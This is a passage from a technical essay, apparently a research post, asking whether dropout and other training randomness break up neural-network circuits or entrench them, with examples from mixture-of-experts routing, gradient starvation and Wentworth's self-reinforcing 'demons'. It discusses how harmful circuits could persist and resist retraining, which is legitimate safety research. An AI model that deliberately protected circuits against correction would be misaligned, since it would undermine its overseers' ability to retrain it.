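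The easiest way to rely less on each unit is to spread the output across several. If n identical units produce the total of 1, with p = 0.5, the lowest achievable average loss is 1/(2(n + 1)). That is 0.25 for one unit, 0.17 for two and 0.1 for four. Each additional copy reduces the loss, but by less than the one before.

Copies help larger circuits too. When p = 0.1, four independent copies of the ten-unit circuit raise the chance that at least one is complete from 35 to 82 per cent. When p = 0.5, they raise it only from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, and reaching 50 per cent would take about 710 copies.

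The same 40 units work far more reliably if each of the circuit's ten positions has four interchangeable units, any of which can work with any unit at the next position. The circuit then fails only if all four units at some position are missing. The chance of success is (1 − p⁴)^10, which is 99.9 per cent for p = 0.1 and still 52 per cent for p = 0.5. This arrangement requires units that work with many partners, a property that genes in sexual species also have, according to the theory of mixability. Such units don't depend on any one partner, which makes a circuit built from them very hard to disable.

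Longer circuits need few extra spare units to survive dropout. Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, prove that in very deep networks dropout almost always leaves at least one path from input to output if the width grows faster than the logarithm of the depth, and almost never does if the width grows more slowly. For a circuit with a hundred positions and p = 0.5, the same calculation gives a 0.2 per cent chance that a path survives with four units at each position, and a 91 per cent chance with ten. These figures are upper limits for a real circuit, because a surviving path may not compute the right answer. Devlin and Sanders leave open whether practical networks come close to the point where paths disappear.

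### Spreading information instead of copying it

Srivastava and colleagues considered whether a network might become robust to dropout by forming many copies of each unit. They called this a poor solution, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. A better code spreads the message out so that the receiver can work out missing pieces from the rest.

For example, three units can carry x, y and x + y, and any two of them are enough to recover both x and y. If each unit is dropped independently with probability p = 0.1, both numbers can be recovered 97 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent if two units carry x and y alone. With four units carrying two copies of each number, the figure is 98 per cent, only slightly better than with three.

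Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, apply this idea to whole networks. Let C be the amount of information that a layer can carry without dropout, D the fraction of units that dropout removes, and N the number of layers with dropout. Without redundancy, every layer loses another fraction D, and the capacity falls to about

C(1 − D)^N

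With an error-correcting code, each layer can repair the losses before passing the information on. The capacity is then about

C(1 − D)

however many layers there are. For D = 0.1 and ten layers, this means 35 per cent of the original capacity without redundancy and 90 per cent with it. For fifty layers, the figures are 0.5 and 90 per cent.

The proof for a single layer treats dropout as a channel that erases symbols. If units never output exactly zero without dropout, a zero shows which unit was dropped, and missing values are easier to recover when their positions are known. The capacity with dropout is then just below C(1 − D), and it approaches that value as the units become more precise. ReLU units often output zero even without dropout, so later layers could not identify dropped units as easily.

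The formulas describe what the best possible code could achieve, and gradient descent may not find that code. Marshall and Kirchner saw signs of more redundant codes at higher dropout rates, but they did not identify the codes. If training does produce such a code, a researcher may find no separate copies, because the information would be stored in the relations among many units that each have other functions too. Ablating one unit would then reveal very little, however important the circuit was.

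### Which circuits gain from redundancy

The objective favors redundant copies only of circuits that lower the loss. With m copies of a harmful circuit at full strength, the expected harm is 1 − p^m, which increases with m, so gradient descent does not favor adding copies. A harmful circuit must become redundant some other way, for instance by growing out of useful parts that dropout had already duplicated, or by having lowered the loss earlier in training.

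But dropout can still select among harmful circuits that already exist. With p = 0.1, the expected gradient is 0.9 for a circuit with one copy and 0.00009 for one with five. The circuits left at the end of training will tend to be those with the most copies, even though nothing pushed them to develop copies. This version of Niplav's worry is more convincing than the claim that dropout pushes harmful circuits to copy themselves.

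An unwanted circuit may also lower the training loss. For example, a model might recognise an object by its usual background, even though developers would prefer it to use the object itself. Dropout would protect this kind of circuit as it protects any other that lowers the loss.

Biology offers some support for the view that shuffling selects for whatever withstands it. Presgraves and colleagues describe how selfish genes in maize, fruit flies, mice and fungi have ended up inside chromosome inversions, stretches of DNA that run backwards and so rarely recombine with the normal version. The mouse t-haplotype has five inversions. Inversions keep the cooperating genes together, but they also make natural selection less efficient at removing harmful mutations, which pile up in the protected region. Some selfish genes have also multiplied, and one species of fruit fly has 12 related copies on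 one chromosome.

The parallel is limited because an inversion interferes with the shuffling itself, whereas a network's weights don't influence which units dropout removes. The closest equivalent would be a circuit that uses parts of the network dropout isn't applied to. Developers normally don't apply dropout to biases, the constants that units add to their inputs, and some apply it only in certain layers. A circuit could also use fewer units. At p = 0.1, a unit survives 90 per cent of the time, so a circuit that fits into a single unit has little need for copies.

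*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) gives an exact theory of a two-layer network that learns to imitate another one, and it contains elements of both arguments. When two hidden units learn the same feature from noisy data without dropout, they also pick up similar noise, because they always train on the same examples. With dropout they train together only part of the time, so their errors differ and partly cancel. This fits the break-up argument, although the two units still share the feature.

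When a network has as many hidden units as features to learn, each unit normally specialises in one feature. Mori and Mignacco find that this happens only if the dropout rate is below a threshold. Above it, every unit remains equally aligned with all the features, so the units do much the same job. Their analysis of this threshold assumes a very low learning rate and simple random inputs, and practical networks may behave differently. Still, it suggests that what random training selects for could depend on the dropout rate.

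### Randomising the strength of regularisation

Another idea is to randomly vary the strength of regularisation, which is any addition to training that discourages overfitting. A common form, weight decay, pulls each weight w towards zero with a force λw, where λ sets the strength. To keep its weights fixed, a circuit would have to balance this pull exactly with an opposite push from the loss. If λ changes at random from step to step, the push would have to match each new value, which an ordinary network cannot predict.

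This prevents a weight from staying exactly constant, but the weight still stays roughly where it is because the average pull is the same as before. Suppose the loss pushes a weight upwards with a constant force of 0.01, and λ is 0.01. The two forces balance at w = 1. If λ is instead 0 or 0.02 with equal probability at each step, and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step from w = 1 moves the weight up or down by 0.001. The average downward pull gets stronger as the weight rises and weaker as it falls, so in the long run the weight's typical distance from 1 is about 0.022.

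The weight therefore fluctuates by about 2 per cent around the same value. In the terms of Wei and colleagues, randomised regularisation adds noise to the updates without changing the average objective, whereas dropout adds noise and also changes the objective. More noise could push a circuit out of a narrow or shallow minimum, depending on the shape of the loss around it, but a circuit in a broad minimum could remain indefinitely. A model that tried to predict its next update would face more uncertainty, though it would not need an exact prediction if it only had to stay near a stable balance.

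### Where the predictions differ

Removing one unit from a trained network does little to show whether dropout has made units independent or produced spare ones. The damage should be limited in either case.

Removing several units together is more informative. If they have separate functions, the damage should roughly add up. If they are four copies of one circuit, removing any three should have almost no effect, and removing the last should eliminate the behaviour. If they form a distributed code, the damage would also stay small at first, then rise steeply once too few units were left to compensate for those removed.

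The arguments also differ on how similar units should be. Breaking up co-adaptation should leave each unit with something of its own to contribute, while selection for robustness should make units easier to predict from one another. To test this, researchers would have to measure how well the rest of a layer predicts each unit at several dropout rates. Comparing units in pairs would miss some of the redundancy. In the code with x, y and x + y, no two units carry the same information, but any two determine the third.

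A retraining experiment comes closest to the practical question. Researchers could train two networks to show the same behaviour, one with dropout and one without, and then train both to stop. The network trained with dropout should lose the behaviour faster if dropout breaks up coupled circuits, and more slowly if dropout builds in spare copies. Researchers should run the second phase both with and without dropout, because the formula for copies gives very different answers in the two cases. The hardest circuits to remove should be those that gained spare copies under dropout and are then trained further without it, because dropout no longer exposes one copy by switching off the others.

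## Whether self-reinforcing circuits form at all

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that training can produce circuits that strengthen themselves or keep competing circuits from developing. Thought experiments and toy models show that such feedback is possible, but real networks provide better evidence of whether it occurs.

### Demons in imperfect search

In 2020, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth published *Demons in Imperfect Search*, a fable in which a ball rolling down a hilly surface represents gradient descent. Where two bumps would push the ball in different directions, it follows one and leaves the other behind. The ball therefore tends to end up beside the bumps that steer it most effectively. Over time these become high walls, and the ball crawls along a nearly flat path between them, although much lower ground lies nearby. Wentworth called such a pattern a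 demon.

One of his real-world examples is the origin of life, in which some early chemicals happened to change the energy barriers around them in ways that produced more of the same chemicals. He thought a demon could form only where a bump that steers the search now will tend to keep steering it later, but he couldn't say which measurable properties a surface needs for one to form.

A circuit that grows because it is already strong could be hard to remove even if it has no goal. A commenter objected that a self-reinforcing feedback loop is not yet an optimiser, so an explanation of demons would have to show them deliberately choosing to reinforce themselves. This is a fair objection to the word "demon", and Wentworth was agnostic about whether demons need intelligence.

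Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, shows that a self-reinforcing loop needs little intelligence. It searched for useful heuristics, or rules of thumb, and designed fleets for a war game. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* explains that each concept had a slot for its creator, which at first always contained Lenat's name. As the program ran, more of these slots held the names of the heuristics that had produced the concepts. According to an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, one heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which made Eurisko use it more often. A commenter on Wentworth's essay bet that this loop would not have developed into anything cleverer. A circuit can't claim credit this way under gradient descent, which recalculates each weight's contribution at every step and keeps no record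 of authorship that the circuit could edit.

Another commenter asked whether simulated annealing, which adds random moves to a search and gradually reduces them, already solves the problem. Wentworth expected demons to appear in any imperfect search, including simulated annealing.

### A search that traps itself

A reader of the essay then tried to produce a demon with gradient descent on a simple function. It has one main direction, x₀, and 16 side directions:

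loss = −x₀ + ε × (x₁ × pattern₁ + … + x₁₆ × pattern₁₆)

The first term makes the loss fall steadily as x₀ grows. Each pattern is a set of hills, made from five random waves, that repeats across the space. The hills start out tiny because the constant ε is only 0.0025, but a pattern's hills get taller as the search moves away from zero along that pattern's own side direction. If the hills of pattern 7 happen to deflect the search towards larger x₇, they grow and deflect it more strongly.

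The published run lasted 5,000 steps. For about the first 2,500, x₀ rose steadily while the side coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to amplify itself, and the side coordinates moved rapidly away from zero. From about step 4,000, the search was stuck in a local valley.

All this happened despite a lot of randomness. The code rescales the gradient to a length of 1, adds a random vector whose typical length is also 1, and multiplies the sum by 0.2. Before that multiplication, the noise along any single side direction is about 0.24, roughly forty times the typical push of about 0.006 from the hills at the start.

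The loop could still form because random pushes largely cancel out. After t steps, noise alone typically moves a side coordinate by about 0.05 × √t, whereas a steady push moves it by an amount proportional to t. Even a steady push of 0.01, one per cent of the rescaled gradient, catches up with the noise after about 600 steps:

| Steps | Typical distance from noise alone | Distance from a steady push of 0.01 |
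|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2,500 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 3.4 | 10 |

In the model, the push also grows with distance, which widens the gap further. Without feedback, noise would not have trapped the search. With every side coordinate at 3.4, the hills would typically add a slope of only about 0.1 along x₀, too little to cancel the main slope of 1. A single pattern would need a side coordinate of very roughly 100 to cancel it. With feedback, the walls kept growing, and noise of constant size could not stop them.

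The model shows only that this can happen. Its author built the feedback in by multiplying each pattern by its own coordinate, and called the model contrived. The plots show only one run. The fixed step length may also matter, since a commenter suggested that steep side slopes take up most of each step and leave little for x₀. Ordinary gradient descent does not rescale its steps to a fixed length.

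It is also unclear whether patterns were competing, as Wentworth's fable requires. Another commenter got the same behaviour with a single side direction and a much larger ε, where there is only one pattern and so no competition. One random seed produced no trap, and the author took this as a sign that selection mattered. The commenter replied that the ridges in that run happened to be exactly perpendicular to x₀, and that the search might simply get caught on the first slanting ridge it meets.

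### Experts that crowd out other experts

A similar feedback loop arises unintentionally in mixture-of-experts networks. In each layer, a router sends every input to a few of many small networks, called experts. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) reported that experts with an early lead get more training and crowd out the rest. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues observed that the router tends to settle on the same few experts, and called the imbalance "self-reinforcing". *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes the same cycle.

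In the 2017 design, the router gives each expert i a score:

score = (input × W)ᵢ + random number × softplus((input × V)ᵢ)

W and V are trainable matrices. The random number comes from a standard normal distribution, and softplus, a smooth function, keeps the noise scale positive. The router keeps the k highest scores and turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs.

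Suppose three experts have scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.5 before noise, and k = 2. Without noise, the first two get weights of about 0.60 and 0.40. The third gets zero, so it learns nothing from this input. If noise lifts its score into the top two, it can train. Noise might therefore help, and *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) says it encourages exploration and stabilises training.

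Shazeer and colleagues also added penalties for imbalance to the loss. One of them adds up each expert's weights over a batch and penalises the variation between these totals. The other does the same for an estimate of how many inputs each expert receives. They tested the penalties on a language model with 256 experts, four of them active for each input. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

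| Penalty on total weights | Penalty on number of inputs | Busiest expert's load relative to the average | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.8 | 39.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.47 | 35.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 35.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.14 | 35.6 |

Every model in this comparison used the noisy router. W and V both started at zero, so the first choices were random. The architecture also applied dropout to the layers' outputs, but this switches off units of the combined output rather than sending inputs to different experts. Without a penalty, the busiest expert still handled about 28 per cent of the inputs, compared with 1.6 per cent under an even split. The model's perplexity was almost the same as that of a balanced model with only 32 experts (39.7), so most of the extra capacity was wasted.

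Noise was therefore not enough. The experiment doesn't show whether it helped at all, because every run included it. Its one indirect use was to make the estimated number of inputs change smoothly, so that gradient descent could act on the second penalty.

Later work shows that noise isn't necessary either. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a router with no noise term and gives each expert an adjustable bias. After every batch, the method adds 0.001 to an expert's bias if the expert received fewer inputs than average, and subtracts 0.001 if it received more. The bias affects only which experts the router selects, not how much weight their outputs get. In a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 4 per cent above average, compared with 72 per cent under a conventional penalty, and perplexity improved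 slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. A model with three billion parameters gave similar results.

The effective remedy is a correction that responds to the imbalance. It always favors underused experts over overused ones, whereas noise is as likely to help either. The 2013 cap on how far an expert could get ahead of the others worked for the same reason.

Current models still rely on such corrections. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the usual penalty as

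n × (f₁P₁ + … + fₙPₙ)

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of inputs that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts the penalty is 1 if everything is even, and 4 if one expert gets everything. Strong penalties can interfere with learning, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may benefit from uneven specialisation even though its hardware runs best with even loads. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that the conventional penalty made the router's weights for different experts nearly three times as similar as the bias method did.

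The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using the bias method together with a penalty. The developers set the penalty relatively high to keep loads balanced on data unlike the original training data. Routing could still become unstable late in training, but gradually shrinking the bias adjustments after an initial period improved stability.

### How much randomness would be enough

Enough randomness can stop this loop in theory. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, analyses two experts with one score each. At each step, the router picks an expert at random, with better odds for the higher score. The chosen expert's score rises in proportion to a, the strength of the feedback, and both scores decay at a rate γ. A temperature T sets how random the choice is, and at a very high temperature it is almost a coin toss.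 The balanced state is stable only if

a ≤ 2γT

With a = 4, γ = 1 and T = 1, the feedback is strong enough that one expert ends up with about 98 per cent of the inputs. A small advantage for the other expert doesn't reverse this, since by Kiselev's formula the scores would need an outside push of about 1.07 in its favour. Raising the temperature to 2 restores the balance, as does a correction of strength 2 for uneven load.

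Random choice alone does little here, because its effects average out when the updates are small. A higher temperature weakens the feedback by giving the weaker expert a larger share of the inputs. In a real router, it would also blur useful distinctions between experts. Kiselev's model ignores most details of real routers, including differences between inputs, and its full analysis covers only two experts.

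Growth of this kind can be slow to reverse. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) attributes this to two effects of a small routing probability. If the router rarely uses an expert, a change in that expert's score has little effect on the loss, so the gradient on the score is small. When the score does change, the probability barely moves. With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, the recovery time is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the neglected expert's starting probability. An expert that starts at 0.1 per cent therefore takes about ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 1 per cent.

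Recovery can be much faster with more than two experts. If the most heavily used experts are also the worst of those other than the neglected one, the router moves probability away from them, and some of it goes to the neglected expert. The recovery time can then grow only with the logarithm of 1/p.

Xu and colleagues also tested recovery in a six-layer language model with eight experts per layer, no balancing penalty and no router noise. They lowered an expert's average probability to between 0.5 and 4 per cent, then measured how many training steps, up to 1,024, it took to return to 5 per cent. The average was 796 steps, counting cases that did not recover in that time as 1,024. Removing part of the gradient that distinguished the neglected expert from a favoured one added 44 steps. So the ordinary gradient can revive a neglected expert without router noise, but slowly. The experts had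 all been in regular use before the researchers suppressed them, which may have made recovery easier.

### Features that leave little gradient for others

Networks without a router can have a related problem. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where a common feature of the data slows the learning of rarer ones. Once the network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example contributes little gradient for learning others.

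With the usual loss for two classes, log(1 + e^(−m)), the gradient with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m), where m measures how confidently the network gives the correct answer. This is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.007 at m = 5, some 75 times weaker. The gradient shrinks for every feature, including the one learned first, so being stronger does not make that feature grow faster. It keeps its lead because the remaining gradient is too weak for the other features to catch up.

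In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified setting and test it on points that form two interlocking crescents. A small gap between the crescents lets a network with 500 hidden units separate them along the horizontal axis alone, with a boundary that passes very close to some points. Dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to produce a curved boundary, which would stay farther from the points. Dropout probably failed because many units carry the horizontal feature, so the network can still use it when some of them are removed. Most of these runs calculated the gradient on all the data at once, so they provide little evidence about the effect of shuffling.

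What worked was a fixed penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident that the gradient disappears. *Gradient Starvation* also reports results on two sets of images:

- **Coloured digits.** The network had to tell low digits from high ones, and in training the colour usually gave the answer away. In testing, the colour was usually misleading. Accuracy was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with the penalty.
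- **Photographs of celebrities.** The task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training images. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 40.35 to 83.24 per cent.

The penalty did not remove the colour feature. When the researchers removed the digits and left only misleading colours, the networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4 per cent, but the one with the penalty was much less confident. It had also learned the shapes, which could outweigh the colour. The researchers tuned the penalty for the digits on the test set, so the improvement there may be somewhat overstated.

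The colour circuit was not entrenched. Training favoured colour because it predicted the labels better than shape did, even though the developers would not want the network to rely on it. In the training data, colour predicted the labels correctly about 85 per cent of the time, whereas shape could do so at most 75 per cent of the time because the researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong.

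### Circuits that compete and share parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) followed two competing strategies through training. The model had two layers with eight attention heads each. It was given two labeled pictures of handwritten characters and had to label a third, which always showed the same character as one of the first two.

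The model could copy the label of the matching picture, which is a form of in-context learning. Or it could memorize the label of each of the 12,800 characters during training and pick that label from the two in its context. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels. A model that copies then gives the swapped label, while one that memorized gives the label from training.

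The copying circuit formed first and dominated, but the remembering circuit gradually replaced it. The two coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. Gradient descent therefore replaced a dominant circuit with a better one, which supports the view that randomness isn't necessary for this to happen.

Circuits that compete in one layer can also help each other form in another. In the model Singh and colleagues studied, both strategies used the second layer, and the switch between them took place almost entirely in the first. When they put the finished second layer into earlier versions of the model, the behaviour of versions from after the initial learning phase hardly changed. A new model learned very slowly on data that only copying could solve, but it learned quickly when given a second layer from a model that had ended up remembering.

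In a further experiment, the researchers first trained a model on data that only the remembering strategy could solve, then switched to the normal data, which allowed both remembering and copying. Copying still appeared for a while if they switched early, but never if they switched late. This suggests that an established circuit can keep another from forming, although here the established circuit also implemented the strategy that training favoured in the long run.

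One small mathematical model treats each strategy as a product of several parts. The strategies share two of these parts, and the network is penalised for having both of the unshared parts at once. In this model, the slower strategy replaces the faster one if it eventually achieves a lower loss. If both can do equally well, the faster one stays, which suggests that a head start matters most in that case. Singh and colleagues then made copying easier by showing exactly the same picture twice, and copying persisted in both a 12-layer model and a smaller one.

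### Which kinds have been observed

Self-reinforcement is well documented in mixture-of-experts models, where the router sends more training examples to experts that gain an early lead. The evidence is weaker for circuits in general, because most have no router controlling which examples they learn from. A stronger circuit can still learn faster because the weights along it multiply together, but this advantage usually ends once the error is gone.

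Researchers have also observed persistence in neglected experts that recover slowly and in features that get too little gradient to develop. The clearest case of entrenchment is unbalanced routing, where networks kept performing worse than a balanced network that the same architecture could learn. None of these experiments showed a model deliberately protecting a circuit, and their results can be explained without such behaviour.

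## Whether dropout and stochastic depth separate parts or duplicate them

Router noise alone did not stop a few experts from dominating a mixture-of-experts network. Dropout and stochastic depth could plausibly do more, because they change the training objective as well as adding noise. Researchers have also tested them for much longer, but most tests measured accuracy on new data. Only a few removed parts of a trained network or tried to change what it had learned.

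### Dropout step by step

Let p be the probability that dropout removes a unit. (Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping it, so their formulas look inverted.) For each training example, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the layer's outputs as usual.
2. Draw a mask, a list with one entry per unit. Each entry is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
3. Multiply each output by its mask entry and divide the result by 1 − p.
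4. Run the rest of the network on these altered outputs and calculate the loss.
5. Calculate the gradient through the units that remain.

The update then uses the average gradient over the mini-batch. After training, the masks and the division both disappear.

The division in step 3 keeps the average output unchanged. With p = 0.2, an output of 4 becomes 5 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, which averages 4. The original version left the surviving outputs alone and shrank the weights after training. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) treats the two versions as equivalent.

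A single linear unit shows what dropout adds to the objective. The unit multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the results. With dropout on the inputs, its output is

w₁x₁m₁/(1 − p) + … + wₙxₙmₙ/(1 − p)

where the m's are the mask entries. Each m/(1 − p) has a mean of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p). The average squared error is the squared error of the mean output plus the variance of the output, and the variances add up because the mask entries are independent. For a correct output y, the average squared error is therefore

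(y − w₁x₁ − … − wₙxₙ)² + p/(1 − p) × (w₁²x₁² + … + wₙ²xₙ²)

The first part is the ordinary squared error without dropout. The second is the penalty that dropout adds. Its leading factor is 0.11 for p = 0.1, 1 for p = 0.5 and 9 for p = 0.9. (If the loss is half the squared error, the penalty is half as large too.)

This penalty, like the approximate one that Wei and colleagues found for deep networks, is larger when a model relies on a single input than when it spreads the weight over several. Suppose ten inputs all equal 1 and the correct output is 1. With p = 0.5, putting a weight of 1 on a single input gives a penalty of 1, while putting 0.1 on each of the ten gives a penalty of 0.1.

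How far the unit spreads its weights depends on what the other inputs contain. Suppose the correct output always equals the first of two inputs, and both inputs have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Without dropout, the best weights are 1 and 0 unless the inputs are identical. With p = 0.5, the best weights are:

| Correlation between the inputs | Weight on the first | Weight on the second |
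|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the correlation is 0.8, the second input is an inferior substitute for the first and adds nothing to it, but dropout still gives it considerable weight as a backup. If the inputs are unrelated, the second can't serve as a backup, and dropout only shrinks the weight on the first. So in this simple case, dropout reduces reliance on any one input by spreading weight across correlated inputs.

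The penalty also depends on how often an input is active. Srivastava and colleagues, who derive the same formula, point out that dropout shrinks a weight more if its input varies a lot. Over a whole data set, the penalty on a weight is proportional to the average square of its input. An input that is 1 in one example out of a thousand, and 0 in the rest, adds a thousandth of the penalty it would add if it were always 1, so dropout does little to discourage reliance on a rare input.

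### From one unit to a deep network

*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the same penalty for a two-layer network, where it applies to the square of each hidden unit's contribution to the output. Training can change what each hidden unit detects, so it can create new backups as well as use existing overlap. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that dropout promotes condensation, in which many units in a layer come to respond to the same few patterns.

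They also compared dropout with gradient descent on the penalised loss, which includes dropout's penalty but not its noise. With a learning rate of 0.005 and p = 0.1, the two gave very similar results on handwritten digits. With a learning rate of 1 and p = 0.7, gradient descent on the penalised loss was less accurate than dropout on new data for most of the run. The penalty therefore approximates dropout well only when the learning rate and dropout rate are small.

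In deeper networks the penalty can even be negative. Helmbold and Long give an example with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and an output, in which every weight is 1. The inputs are 1 and −1, and the correct output is 8. The inputs cancel, so the full network outputs 0 and has a squared error of 64. Dropout removes each input and hidden unit half the time and doubles the values of the rest. If it removes only the input of −1, the network outputs 8, which is correct. If it also removes one hidden unit, the output is 4. In every other case the output is 0. The average squared error with dropout is 54, so the penalty is −10.

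In this example, dropout makes a network whose inputs cancel each other look better than it is. Helmbold and Long constructed the example by hand, and it does not show that practical networks end up in this state. But it disproves the claim that dropout always penalises parts for interfering with each other.

Helmbold and Long also prove that the dropout objective has no isolated local minima in networks with at least two layers of weights. This doesn't imply that dropout helps dislodge entrenched circuits, because the proof scales up the weights in one layer and scales down those in another to compensate, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A network can still get stuck in a valley of equivalent weights, and ReLU networks without dropout have the same kind of valleys.

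### What the first experiments measured

The original claim that dropout reduces co-adaptation rested largely on pictures. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* compares networks trained with and without dropout to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 500 units, and the paper shows the incoming weights of 100 randomly chosen first-layer units from each as images. The images looked like pen strokes for networks trained with dropout but were hard to interpret for the others. The researchers took this as confirmation that dropout had made the features less co-adapted.

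Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Each had 256 hidden units, and they had similar errors on new images. Individual units did not seem to detect anything meaningful in the network trained without dropout, while those in the network trained with dropout (p = 0.5) seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots. With dropout, the average output of the hidden units also fell from about 2.0 to about 0.7, and few units responded strongly to any one image.

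The networks did differ in these ways, but neither experiment measured whether units depended on each other. That would have required removing a unit's partners and checking whether the unit was still useful. A unit that detects a recognisable stroke may still depend on others, and two units that detect the same stroke may be duplicates.

The accuracy results also can't show whether dropout separates parts or duplicates them. The best published result for a standard network on the digits, without tricks such as extra training images, was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropout on the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the pixels too reduced it to about 110. But these networks also had a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights, which may explain part of the improvement. And dropout might improve accuracy for other reasons, for instance because the final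 network approximates an average of the many smaller networks that the masks create.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that dropout brought no improvement with only 100 or 500 training examples, because the network had enough weights to overfit despite the noise. Whatever it used to memorise the examples evidently still worked when units were randomly removed.

### Removing units from the finished network

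Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested more directly whether dropout leads to copying. They reasoned that a network that memorises its training data could become robust to dropout by copying information to a few other units. Training would not encourage more copies than the dropout rate required, so such a network should tolerate losing up to about that fraction of its units and fail quickly beyond it.

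They trained networks with two hidden layers on the handwritten digits, with p set to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Some networks had the true labels and others had random labels, which a network can only learn by memorising them. They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training data.

All the networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of missing units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels, as the copying hypothesis predicts. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust whatever their dropout rate, so most of their robustness probably came from something other than dropout. Dropout thus seems to have made the networks that memorised random labels about as redundant as it required.

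The experiment doesn't show that the redundancy consisted of copies. With separate copies, the damage should grow fairly gradually as more units are removed. If each item has three copies, for example, randomly removing 30 per cent of the units destroys all the copies of an item 3 per cent of the time, and removing 70 per cent does so 34 per cent of the time. A distributed code, which fails more abruptly, fits the result at least as well. The experiment also removed units by setting them to zero, as dropout does during training, so a different kind of ablation might have caused more damage.

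A similar test on an image-recognition network gave a result that is harder to reconcile with the early pictures. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a network trained with dropout, which removed half the channels in the fifth convolutional layer at each training step. (A channel is a unit that detects the same pattern anywhere in the image.) The researchers measured how much removing each channel lowered accuracy on the class that depended on it most. Dropout greatly reduced this loss for all the channels. It also greatly reduced the number of channels that responded to a recognisable concept, and lowered the network's accuracy by 2 per cent.

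In 2012, features that were easier to interpret counted as evidence that units had become independent. Here dropout made individual units both less important and harder to interpret, which suggests that it spread information about each class across more units. Both observations may be correct, since one experiment looked at the first layer of a small digit network and the other at a late layer of a deeper network, but together they show that interpretability is a poor measure of independence.

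### Fewer features in the same number of units

If dropout makes a network store things redundantly, the network should have room for fewer different things. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found a pattern like this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They trained networks with a hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 units, and dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, on three tasks at once. Each task was to determine whether an odd number of four particular bits were 1.

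To count features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden layer. This is a second network that rewrites the layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They calculated each pattern's share s of the total activity, and then the number of effective features:

effective features = e^H, where H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

Four patterns with equal shares of the activity count as four effective features. If one pattern has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the four count as about 2.6.

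The number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50 per cent, as the dropout rate rose. It fell sharply in narrow networks and less in wider ones. Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units, which leaves less room for others, so the network loses the less important ones. The difference between narrow and wide networks fits this explanation, because wider networks have more room.

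However, they did not count how many units carried each feature, and they call the finding preliminary. Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, and a network that has learned less of the task will probably have fewer features, even if it stores none of them redundantly. Comparing networks of equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations, and so would removing units in groups.

### Changing what a model has learned

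Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, ran the experiment closest to the question of entrenchment. They trained language models with and without dropout, then tried to change facts the models had learned.

A fact is entrenched if it stays in the model after the objective favours a model without it. Spare copies of a fact should make it harder to change, because an edit might miss some of them, while independent parts should make it easier to change.

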